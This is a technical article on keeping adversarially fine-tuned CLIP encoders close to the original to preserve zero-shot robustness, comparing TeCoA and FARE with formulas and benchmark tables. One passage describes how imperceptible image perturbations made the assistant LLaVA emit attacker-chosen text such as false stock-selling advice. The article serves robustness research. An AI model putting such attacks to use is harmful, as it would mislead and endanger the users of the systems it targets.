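# Keeping fine-tuned embeddings close to a pretrained encoder to preserve zero-shot robustness

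## CLIP, adversarial images and zero-shot robustness

A proximity penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows as the network's outputs move away from those of an earlier, frozen copy. Researchers use it mostly on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and that places images and texts in one shared space. CLIP can sort photographs into categories for which it was given no labelled examples, but an attacker can make it misclassify them by changing each pixel by an amount too small to see. Adversarial fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on images altered in this way, removes much of this weakness. It also moves the model away from what it learned in pretraining, and accuracy on ordinary images drops. The penalty limits this drift. The distance is usually measured between the two copies' vectors for an image or between the class probabilities computed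 from those vectors.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with texts from the internet. The model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each output a vector, or embedding, of the same length: 512 numbers in the version called ViT-B/32, 768 in the larger ViT-L/14. (ViT stands for vision transformer, B and L for base and large, and the last number gives the side, in pixels, of the patches into which the network cuts the image.) Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. The loss rewarded a high cosine similarity between an image and its own text, and a low one between that image and the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

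$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2},$$

so it depends on their directions and ignores their lengths.

Classification needs no further training. For each class one writes a short text, typically "A photo of a dog." with the class name in place of the dog, and runs it through the text encoder. The image goes through the image encoder, and the prediction is the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is zero-shot classification. To get probabilities as well, CLIP divides each similarity by a number τ, the temperature, and applies the softmax function. With $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder and $t_1,\dots,t_K$ for the class texts, the probability of class $k$ is

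$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),g(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}.$$

In an invented example, a photograph of a dog has similarity 0.27 to the dog text, 0.24 to the cat text and 0.18 to the truck text. Without a temperature, softmax turns these into nearly uniform probabilities of 35%, 34% and 32%. Dividing the similarities by τ = 0.01 gives 27, 24 and 18, and the probabilities become about 95%, 5% and 0.01%. CLIP learned its temperature during training, starting from 0.07. Radford's team capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100, which keeps τ at or above 0.01, because training became unstable otherwise.

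The temperature never changes which class comes first, but it does change how much a small movement of the image embedding affects the probabilities. At τ = 0.01, a shift of 0.03 in the gap between two similarities multiplies the odds between those classes by about twenty. The dog and cat similarities in the example above differ by only 0.03, so a shift of that size could close the gap.

Once the class texts are encoded, the text side of the classifier is a fixed list of vectors, and a new list gives a new classifier for the same image encoder. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 categories, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Results on other datasets were uneven. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak on satellite images, object counting and German traffic signs, and robustness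 papers that average over a dozen datasets can hide these weaknesses.

### Adversarial images and the pixel budget

An adversarial image is an altered copy of an image that a model misclassifies although the alteration is small. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, put this formally for zero-shot classification. Given an image $x$ with true class $y$, an adversarial image $z$ satisfies

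$$\arg\max_k \cos(f(z),g(t_k))\neq y,\qquad \|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

and $z$ must itself be a valid image. The ℓ∞ norm of a difference is its largest single entry, so the second condition caps the change to every red, green and blue value separately. The cap ε is the perturbation budget. An attacker may use all of it on every value at once.

Papers write ε in units of 1/255 because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changes smaller than one unit are lost in storage, so a classifier's output should not depend on them. Under a budget of 2/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122. At 4/255 it can move by four, or 1.6% of the full range. Schlarmann's group judged changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible, and thought a user paying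 close attention could notice 4/255.

Goodfellow's team used a linear model to explain how such small changes to an image can do so much damage. A linear model multiplies its input by a weight vector $w$ and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of the matching weight's sign, the output moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each contribution is tiny, but the sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the limit ε on each change stays the same. CLIP's ViT-B/32 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 values. If all the weights had the same size, this attack would shift a linear output about 390 times as far as random plus-or-minus noise of equal strength typically does, since random contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow's team argued that they are close enough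 to linear for the same attack to work. The success of a one-step attack built on that assumption supports the argument.

That one-step attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value by ε accordingly. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the move in smaller steps and corrects after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

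$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, θ is the network's weights, α is the step size, and $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of images within the budget around $x$. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. For example, with ε = 2/255, a value that started at 120 and has reached 123 returns to 122. Against CLIP, the gradient runs back from the similarity scores through the image encoder to the pixels, while the text embeddings stay constant. The attacker therefore needs the image encoder's weights, which OpenAI has published.

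PGD can get stuck because the loss has many separate peaks inside the budget. Mądry's group restarted the attack from up to 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the peaks were far apart but almost equal in height. They therefore conjectured, based on experiments with handwritten digits and the small photographs in CIFAR-10, that PGD can stand in for every gradient-based attack. Evaluations of CLIP now mostly use APGD, a stronger variant that sets its own step size, or AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes APGD.

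### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry's group wrote it as one problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss, and PGD approximates it. The outer minimisation updates the weights to lower the loss on the images that PGD found. Because each update changes the network, earlier adversarial images become less effective, and training has to generate new ones at every step. Every PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten steps plus the weight update take about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

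Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them, and it means little unless the attack and its perturbation budget are also reported. It is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under that budget, since a weak attack can miss adversarial images that a stronger one would find.

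CLIP is valued for handling datasets outside its training, so it should also resist attacks on those datasets. Mao and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* and set the test that most later work follows. They fine-tuned on one dataset, ImageNet, then attacked and evaluated the model on ImageNet and on 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning. Zero-shot robustness is robust accuracy on the datasets not used in fine-tuning. They also introduced the usual baseline, TeCoA, which fine-tunes with class labels and no proximity penalty.

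Undefended CLIP has essentially no adversarial robustness. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports that ViT-B/32 averaged 65.60% clean accuracy and 0.35% robust accuracy at 2/255 on ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. The larger ViT-L/14 is more accurate on clean images but no more robust. Over 13 zero-shot datasets, Schlarmann and colleagues found that it averaged 73.1% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under two 100-iteration APGD attacks at 2/255. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports 0% robust accuracy for CLIP under AutoAttack at 4/255 on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday-object photographs.

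Under attack, CLIP does far worse than random guessing. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, guessing would get 10% right, but Cui's group measured a drop from 87.55% to 0.11%. On PCAM, a medical dataset with only two classes, Schlarmann's group measured 52.0% before the attack and 0.0% after it. The attack moves the image embedding towards a wrong text on nearly every picture. If it only removed information from the image, the classifier would be guessing and would still be right half the time on PCAM.

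### Why people repair the encoder they have

CLIP could be trained adversarially from the start, but the compute required deters most groups. The largest of the original vision transformers took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs without adversarial attacks, and adversarial training often adds five to ten times more compute, according to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning takes far less. Schlarmann's group made two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image, and estimated that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. The image counts support that estimate: two passes over 1.28 million images are 0.02% of 32 passes over 400 million, and the attack steps increase the compute about elevenfold.

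Wang and colleagues trained a model from scratch, ΔCLIP, in about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips. They saved compute by starting with small images and only two PGD steps, then increasing both later. ΔCLIP reached 74.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. Since training from scratch works, the case for fine-tuning now rests on its needing less compute and its compatibility with existing systems.

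Compatibility matters because CLIP's image encoder is also widely used outside classification. LLaVA, an assistant that answers questions about pictures, passes each image through CLIP's encoder, converts the result with a small trained layer, and hands it to the language model Vicuna. OpenFlamingo does something similar with a different language model. Both keep the encoder frozen, so their connecting parts were trained on CLIP's existing embeddings. Some newer systems fine-tune the encoder as well. Anyone who swaps in an encoder with a different embedding space has to train the connecting parts again, as Wang's group did when they built new versions of LLaVA on ΔCLIP. An encoder that keeps its old embeddings can replace the original without this retraining.

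The assistant also inherits the frozen encoder's weakness to adversarial images. Schlarmann's group altered images by at most 2/255 to make LLaVA-1.5 output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell one's stocks because markets were crashing. They tried six target strings on 25 images each, with 10,000 APGD iterations per image, and succeeded all 150 times. The attacks transfer between assistants too. Images the group had built against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 cut LLaVA's captioning score on COCO from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two systems share a CLIP encoder but use different language models.

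### Two ways to measure distance

Keeping an encoder close to its old self requires a definition of close. Call the frozen original the reference encoder, $f_0$, and the copy in training $f_\theta$. The squared L2 distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the sum of the squared differences between their $d$ entries:

$$\|u-v\|_2^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i-v_i)^2.$$

The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors $u$ and $v$ grows when they point in different directions and also when they differ only in length. If both vectors have length one, it equals $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so it depends only on the angle between them.

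The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same $K$ classes by averaging the logarithm of their ratio, with $p$ supplying the weights:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree. Unlike a true distance, it depends on the order of $p$ and $q$. For $p=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $q=(0.5,\,0.5)$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.37 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.51. With CLIP, $p$ and $q$ are the softmax outputs of the two encoders for the same list of class texts. A KL penalty therefore depends on that list and on the temperature, whereas the squared L2 distance between embeddings depends on neither.

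## How adversarial fine-tuning damages a pretrained encoder

TeCoA, the usual baseline for making CLIP robust, trains the image encoder to classify attacked images correctly. Its loss includes neither of these distances, so it doesn't limit how far the encoder moves from the original. Its results therefore show the damage that a proximity penalty has to prevent.

### How TeCoA trains the encoder

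TeCoA stands for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Before training, CLIP's text encoder embeds the class texts of a labelled dataset, usually ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. TeCoA freezes the text encoder, so these embeddings stay the same throughout training.

Training then proceeds as ordinary adversarial training with the cross-entropy loss. For an altered image $z$ whose correct class is $y$, this loss is

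$$L(z,y)=-\log p_y(z),$$

where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class. PGD alters each image to raise the loss, and the optimiser changes only the image encoder's weights to lower it. Schlarmann and colleagues leave the temperature τ out of their formula for this loss, presumably for brevity. Without it, the correct class among 1,000 could never reach a probability above 0.7%, since cosine similarities only run from −1 to 1.

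The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which training pushes an image embedding. Write $\hat u$ for the image embedding and $\hat t_k$ for the text embeddings, all scaled to length one. The push is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\hat t_y-\sum_{k}p_k\,\hat t_k\Big).$$

If an attack makes the encoder classify a dog photograph as 95% cat and 5% dog, the bracket equals 0.95 × (dog text embedding − cat text embedding). Training therefore pushes the image embedding away from "cat" and towards "dog". The truck text embedding has almost no influence because its probability is near zero.

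### The first results

When Mao's group introduced TeCoA in December 2022, they compared two training losses and two ways of adapting CLIP. The alternative loss was standard adversarial training with one-hot labels, which are lists of zeros with a single one at the correct class. The alternative to fine-tuning was visual prompting, which leaves the encoder's weights alone and learns extra values to add to every input. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models*, listed the results for ViT-B/32:

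| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 64.56% | 6.57% |
| Fine-tuning with one-hot labels | 18.49% | 10.62% |
| TeCoA with visual prompting | 53.00% | 32.00% |
| TeCoA with fine-tuning | 55.97% | 38.18% |

The model in the last row is 31.6 points more robust than undefended CLIP, which fits the average gain of over 31 points that *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* reports for ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The attack was probably mild. The group's example training command sets a budget of 1/255 and two PGD steps, and undefended CLIP kept 6.57% accuracy, whereas its accuracy falls to almost zero in later evaluations with a larger budget.

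One-hot training nearly destroyed the model. A one-hot label identifies a class by its position in a list, not its name, so the image encoder can fit the labels with embeddings that no longer match any text. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for CLIP, attributes the collapse to this broken link between the image and text encoders. Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, add that one-hot training makes the model robust only on the task it was trained on. TeCoA restores the link by using text embeddings as targets. Because related classes have similar descriptions, robustness learned on one can carry over to others.

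TeCoA still lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues presented it as a partial solution to what they called a catch-22, in which CLIP is vulnerable without adversarial training but loses zero-shot ability with it.

### The size of the loss

*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 paper on a competing method, objected that Mao's group had shown TeCoA to work only against extremely small changes. Later measurements by Cui and colleagues support this objection. They trained ViT-B/32 with TeCoA at four budgets and attacked each model at the budget it had trained on. Robust accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 38.43% at 1/255 to 13.95% at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell from 56.31% to 37.45%, compared with 65.60% for the original model. A larger budget requires the encoder to give similar outputs over a wider range of altered images, and each increase removed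 more of CLIP's original ability.

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; not the ΔCLIP group) introduced PMG-AFT and separated the effect of the attack from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The team fine-tuned ViT-B/32 for ten epochs on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. Average clean accuracy fell from 59.98% for the original model to 54.76% after ordinary fine-tuning on unmodified images, and to 46.99% after TeCoA at 1/255. Fine-tuning without adversarial images thus produced about two fifths of the drop seen with TeCoA.

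The PCAM entry behind the 46.99% average looks like a copying error. The TeCoA model's listed accuracy on PCAM, a medical dataset, is 37.89%, identical to its accuracy on Stanford Cars. With that entry the row averages 45.97%, while the stated average would require a PCAM accuracy of about 54%. The one-point difference in the average does not affect the comparison.

Schlarmann's group found that fine-tuning ViT-L/14 with TeCoA at 2/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet, the training dataset, from 74.9% to 80.2%. Accuracy fell nearly everywhere else, and the average over 13 other datasets dropped from 73.1% to 60.0%. Testing only on ImageNet would therefore miss the damage. The smaller ViT-B/32 lost accuracy even on ImageNet, falling from 61.89% to 55.66% at the same budget in measurements by Cui's group.

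| Model and fine-tuning data | Budget | Test datasets | Clean, before | Clean, after TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, TinyImageNet (Wang and colleagues) | 1/255 | 16 | 59.98% | 46.99% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet (Cui and colleagues) | 2/255 | 16 | 65.60% | 49.20% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet (Schlarmann and colleagues) | 2/255 | 13, without ImageNet | 73.1% | 60.0% |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet (Schlarmann and colleagues) | 4/255 | 13, without ImageNet | 73.1% | 54.2% |

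Losing clean accuracy also limits robustness, because an image that the model misclassifies without an attack counts as an error under attack too. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy. For example, under attacks at 2/255, the ViT-L/14 model trained at 4/255 reached 42.3% on the 13 zero-shot datasets, slightly less than the 43.6% of the model trained at 2/255. The model trained at 4/255 kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was 5.8 points lower.

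### Only the training classes constrain the embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues named two ways TeCoA's loss allows this damage. One is that the loss uses a fixed list of class texts, so its gradient pushes embeddings only along differences between the text embeddings of the training classes, and no other text affects the loss.

TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so the differences between its text embeddings span at most 199 of the 512 dimensions in a ViT-B/32 embedding. An image embedding can move in the remaining 313 or more dimensions without changing which TinyImageNet class ranks first.

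An invented example in three dimensions shows the harm. The training classes are dog, with text embedding (1, 0, 0), and truck, with (0, 1, 0). Poodle, at (0.6, 0, 0.8), and wolf, at (0.6, 0, −0.8), were not used in training. The original encoder places a photograph of a poodle at (0.6, 0.2, 0.7), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the poodle text and −0.21 to the wolf text. Suppose fine-tuning moves the photograph to (0.6, 0.2, −0.7). Its similarities to dog and truck stay the same, so the loss does not change, but the zero-shot classifier now labels it a wolf.

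ImageNet's 1,000 texts can cover all the dimensions of the embedding, so comparing the number of texts with the number of dimensions no longer shows that some are left unconstrained. The constraint is still uneven, because only the few rival classes with a noticeable probability for an image affect how the loss moves its embedding. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to a further loss of detail. Each photograph had its own text in pretraining, but TeCoA gives the roughly 1,300 photographs in a single ImageNet dog class the same sentence as their target, so the loss gives the encoder no reason to keep them apart.

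The results by dataset mostly fit this account. On ViT-L/14 at 2/255, TeCoA lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on STL-10, a set of ten everyday animals and vehicles, and by 1.2 points on ImageNet-S, which contains sketches of ImageNet's own classes. It lowered accuracy by 27.8 points on car models and 27.4 on flower species, two tasks that depend on distinctions few ImageNet classes require. The largest drop, from 62.6% to 26.1%, was on the satellite images of EuroSAT. The missing texts cannot explain this drop, because FARE, which fine-tunes on the same photographs without any class texts, fell to 25.4%. Much of the loss must come from training only on ordinary photographs or from training for robustness itself.

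### The loss leaves the length of the embedding free

The other weakness comes from cosine similarity, which ignores length. For example, the image embedding $u=(3,4)$ has length 5, so its cosine similarity with the text embedding $t=(1,0)$ is 3/5, or 0.6. Doubling $u$ gives $(6,8)$, which has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 6/10, also 0.6. Every class probability and TeCoA's loss stay the same, even though the squared L2 distance between the original and doubled embeddings is $3^2+4^2=25$.

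Rescaling an embedding doesn't affect a zero-shot classifier, but it does affect a system that reads the embedding directly. If the next layer multiplies the embedding's two entries by 2 and 1 and adds the results, doubling the embedding raises the output from 10 to 20. Schlarmann's group pointed out that the scaling factor may differ for each image. Shrinking the connecting layer's weights would correct for a factor shared by all images, but if the factors differ, the layer would need retraining. This problem can affect assistants such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo because they use CLIP embeddings that have not been scaled to length one.

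LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both got worse on unmodified images when Schlarmann's group swapped in TeCoA encoders without retraining anything else. LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets fell from 76.2 to 61.6 with the encoder trained at 2/255, and to 55.2 with the one trained at 4/255. OpenFlamingo's average fell from 53.0 to 46.4 and 41.9. LLaVA also reported more objects that were not in the picture. Its score on POPE, a benchmark for such errors, dropped from 84.5 to 75.9 with the 2/255 encoder. In one example, a busy city street full of traffic was described as a large group of people standing in a parking lot.

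These scores do not isolate the effect of embedding length, since an assistant also performs worse when embeddings point in new directions. The distinction matters because Schlarmann and colleagues expected that retraining the connecting layer could correct the lengths, but saw no easy way to fix the distortion of classes outside the training list.

### How far the weights move

Wang and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning on TinyImageNet moves CLIP's weights from their original values. They used the relative L2 distance, which is the length of the vector of weight changes divided by the length of the original weight vector. This distance grew throughout training for both ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning, and it grew more for adversarial fine-tuning. Their explanation is that adversarial images lie far from the natural images CLIP was trained on, so the encoder's weights have to change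 more to classify them correctly.

The method whose weights moved further also lost more accuracy, but weight distance is still a poor measure of damage. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes many weights but leaves every output the same. In the same paper, visual prompting leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, yet TeCoA with visual prompts averaged only 28.50% clean accuracy, far below the 46.99% of TeCoA with fine-tuning. The learned additions to the input were enough to damage the outputs. This is a reason to measure drift in the encoder's outputs, as both L2 and KL penalties do.

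*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) compares the encoder's internal activations before and after adversarial fine-tuning. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images at a given layer. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so a score below 1 means the arrangement itself differs. The scores drop most in the middle of the encoder, in layers 4 to 8, and they drop further for models trained with large perturbation budgets, such as TeCoA at 4/255. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning without any attack also changes the geometry of CLIP's image representations, which is consistent with the loss of accuracy on unmodified images that Wang's group found.

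### Forgetting is not robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues call the damage overfitting and relate it to the "adversarial overfitting" known from adversarial training, which is more commonly called robust overfitting. Their use of "overfitting" covers two different failures, robust overfitting and forgetting. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising as adversarial training continues, while robust accuracy on held-out images from the same dataset peaks and then falls. This can happen even to a network trained from random weights, which has no earlier abilities to forget. Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the encoder had before fine-tuning, and it shows up on datasets not used in fine-tuning.

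Researchers can detect robust overfitting by comparing performance on training and held-out images of one dataset over the course of a run, but detecting forgetting requires comparing the fine-tuned encoder with the reference encoder on other tasks.

Schlarmann's ViT-L/14 results are a clear case of forgetting. After two epochs of TeCoA at 2/255, the model was more accurate than the original on ImageNet's test images, both clean and under attack (62.3% at 2/255), but it had lost 13.1 points of clean accuracy on the 13 other datasets.

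The TinyImageNet experiment is harder to interpret. TeCoA also lowered clean accuracy on the training dataset, from 56.03% to 48.83%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 58.59%. Robust overfitting could explain the drop, since the model trained for ten epochs on a small dataset, but so could the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. Telling these explanations apart would require robust accuracy on training and held-out images after each epoch, not only accuracies from the end of training.

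The standard remedy for robust overfitting is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks, but this offers little protection against forgetting. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on other datasets had already dropped while ImageNet accuracy was still higher than before fine-tuning, so a stopping rule based only on ImageNet accuracy would have allowed training to continue.

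## Penalising squared distance between embeddings

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) addresses both of TeCoA's weaknesses by changing the training target. Instead of pulling an attacked image towards the text of its class, as TeCoA does, FARE pulls it towards the original CLIP's embedding of the same image before the attack, and the loss is the squared L2 distance between the two embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues wanted an encoder that could replace CLIP's in existing systems without any retraining, which requires clean images to keep their old embeddings and attacked images to get nearly the same ones.

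### One training step

Take a training image $x$. The reference encoder $f_0$ embeds it, and this embedding is the target for the whole step. PGD then searches the perturbation budget for the altered image $z$ whose embedding under the encoder in training, $f_\theta(z)$, lies furthest from the target. Finally the optimiser changes the weights θ so that $f_\theta(z)$ moves back towards it. Over a training set of $n$ images, the whole problem is

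$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\theta(z)-f_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Neither the attack nor the update uses labels or text, so any images could serve as training data. Schlarmann's group used ImageNet without its labels to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

For at least the first update, the attack must start from a random point within the budget. The two encoders are still identical then, so the distance and its gradient are both zero at $x$, and an attack starting there would have no direction to follow. FARE's early steps can also be unstable. LORE, a variant with an explicit limit on clean drift, aims to fix this.

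For an attacked image with embedding $u$ and target $v$, the push that training gives the embedding is

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\|u-v\|_2^2=2(v-u).$$

FARE's squared-distance penalty pulls each embedding straight back toward the original, in every dimension. TeCoA's loss pushes embeddings only along differences between class texts, so the poodle photograph in the earlier example could move from (0.6, 0.2, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.2, −0.7) without increasing the loss. Under FARE, the same move adds 1.4² = 1.96 to the loss, and gradient descent pushes the third coordinate back up, even though neither training class uses it.

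### Why one term covers clean and attacked images

The formula compares the reference embedding only with attacked images, yet it also limits clean drift. An attacker may choose to change nothing, so the clean image $x$ is one of the images within the budget. The largest distance over the budget is therefore at least the distance at $x$:

$$\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\;\le\;\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f_\theta(z)-f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

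Suppose the right-hand side is 4 for some image. Every version of the image within the budget, including the clean one, has an embedding at most 2 away from the reference embedding. By the triangle inequality, any two of these embeddings are at most 4 apart. A small loss therefore keeps the embeddings both close to CLIP's and stable under attack, without a weight to balance the two goals. The inequality holds for the true maximum, but PGD can only approximate that maximum from below, and training lowers the loss only on the training images.

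Schlarmann's group measured both distances on 500 ImageNet validation images, with a 100-step APGD attack at 4/255:

| Encoder (training budget) | Mean squared distance, clean | Mean squared distance, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE (2/255) | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 47.6 | 81.9 |

At either budget, FARE's clean drift is six to seven times smaller than TeCoA's in squared distance. Some of TeCoA's drift is harmless to a zero-shot classifier because cosine similarity ignores changes in embedding length. Doubling FARE's training budget lowered the distance under attack from 103.9 to 81.9 but raised clean drift from 32.7 to 47.6. The budget therefore mainly controls the trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

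All of these images come from the encoders' training dataset. Drift is probably larger on unfamiliar images, such as EuroSAT's satellite photos, where FARE's accuracy collapsed along with TeCoA's.

### From distance to cosine similarity

Zero-shot classification depends on cosine similarity, and FARE penalises L2 distance. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. For any image $x$ and any text embedding $t$,

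$$\big|\cos(f_\theta(x),t)-\cos(f_0(x),t)\big|\;\le\;\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|f_\theta(x)\|_2}\right)\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2 .$$

The text $t$ can be anything, including the name of a class that never appeared in training.

The proof is short. Write $a$ for the reference embedding, $b$ for the fine-tuned one, and put a hat on a vector to mean that it has been scaled to length one. The change in cosine similarity is then $|\hat t\cdot(\hat a-\hat b)|$. Because $\hat t$ has length one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to $\|\hat a-\hat b\|_2$. Adding and subtracting $b/\|a\|_2$ gives

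$$\hat a-\hat b=\frac{a-b}{\|a\|_2}+b\left(\frac{1}{\|a\|_2}-\frac{1}{\|b\|_2}\right).$$

The fraction with $a-b$ has length $\|a-b\|_2/\|a\|_2$. The remaining term has length $\big|\|b\|_2-\|a\|_2\big|/\|a\|_2$, which is also at most $\|a-b\|_2/\|a\|_2$ because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. The two lengths therefore add up to at most $2\|a-b\|_2/\|a\|_2$. Exchanging $a$ and $b$ gives the bound $2\|a-b\|_2/\|b\|_2$, so the smaller of the two bounds holds.

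For example, let the reference embedding be (3, 4) and the fine-tuned one (3.3, 3.6). They differ by (0.3, −0.4), a distance of 0.5. Their lengths are 5 and about 4.88, so the smaller factor is 2/5 and the theorem's bound is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For the text embedding (0, 1), the cosine similarity falls from 0.8 to 3.6/4.88, or about 0.737. This change of 0.063 is less than a third of the bound.

At the distances that FARE reaches in practice, the theorem's bound is too loose to guarantee that a prediction stays the same. In the earlier example, the dog and cat similarities differed by 0.03, so dog is sure to stay ahead only if each similarity changes by less than 0.015. A mean squared drift of 32.7 corresponds to a distance of about 5.7. At that distance, the theorem guarantees a small enough change only if the embedding's norm is above 2 × 5.7/0.015, or 760, and CLIP's embeddings have far smaller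 norms. The bound assumes that the embedding moves in the worst possible direction for the text, which real drift rarely does. The theorem is a good reason to penalise this distance, but the accuracy that survives has to be measured by testing.

### The training recipe

Schlarmann's group fine-tuned ViT-L/14 for two epochs on ImageNet, using batches of 128 images at 224 by 224 pixels and ten PGD steps per image with a step size of 1/255. The learning rate rose to 0.00001 over the first 7% of training and then declined along a cosine curve. They trained one encoder with perturbations of up to 2/255 and another with perturbations of up to 4/255, and trained TeCoA encoders on the same schedule for comparison.

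A vision transformer produces one vector for each image patch and one more, the class token, which CLIP turns into the embedding used for classification. FARE's loss uses only the class token. In early experiments, including the patch vectors took more memory and computation and did not improve results. Replacing the squared L2 distance with the sum of absolute differences left accuracy almost unchanged.

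The learning rate mattered more. In trials on the smaller ViT-B/32 at a budget of 4/255, a rate ten times higher raised ImageNet robust accuracy at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2%, but cut average clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. The group chose the lower rate to protect accuracy outside ImageNet. Even at that rate, ViT-B/32's average clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets fell 15.5 points from its original 64.1%, so the penalty reduces forgetting but does not prevent it.

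### Zero-shot accuracy against TeCoA

These are the averages for ViT-L/14 over the 13 datasets other than ImageNet, under the same pair of APGD attacks as before:

| Encoder (training budget) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
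| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

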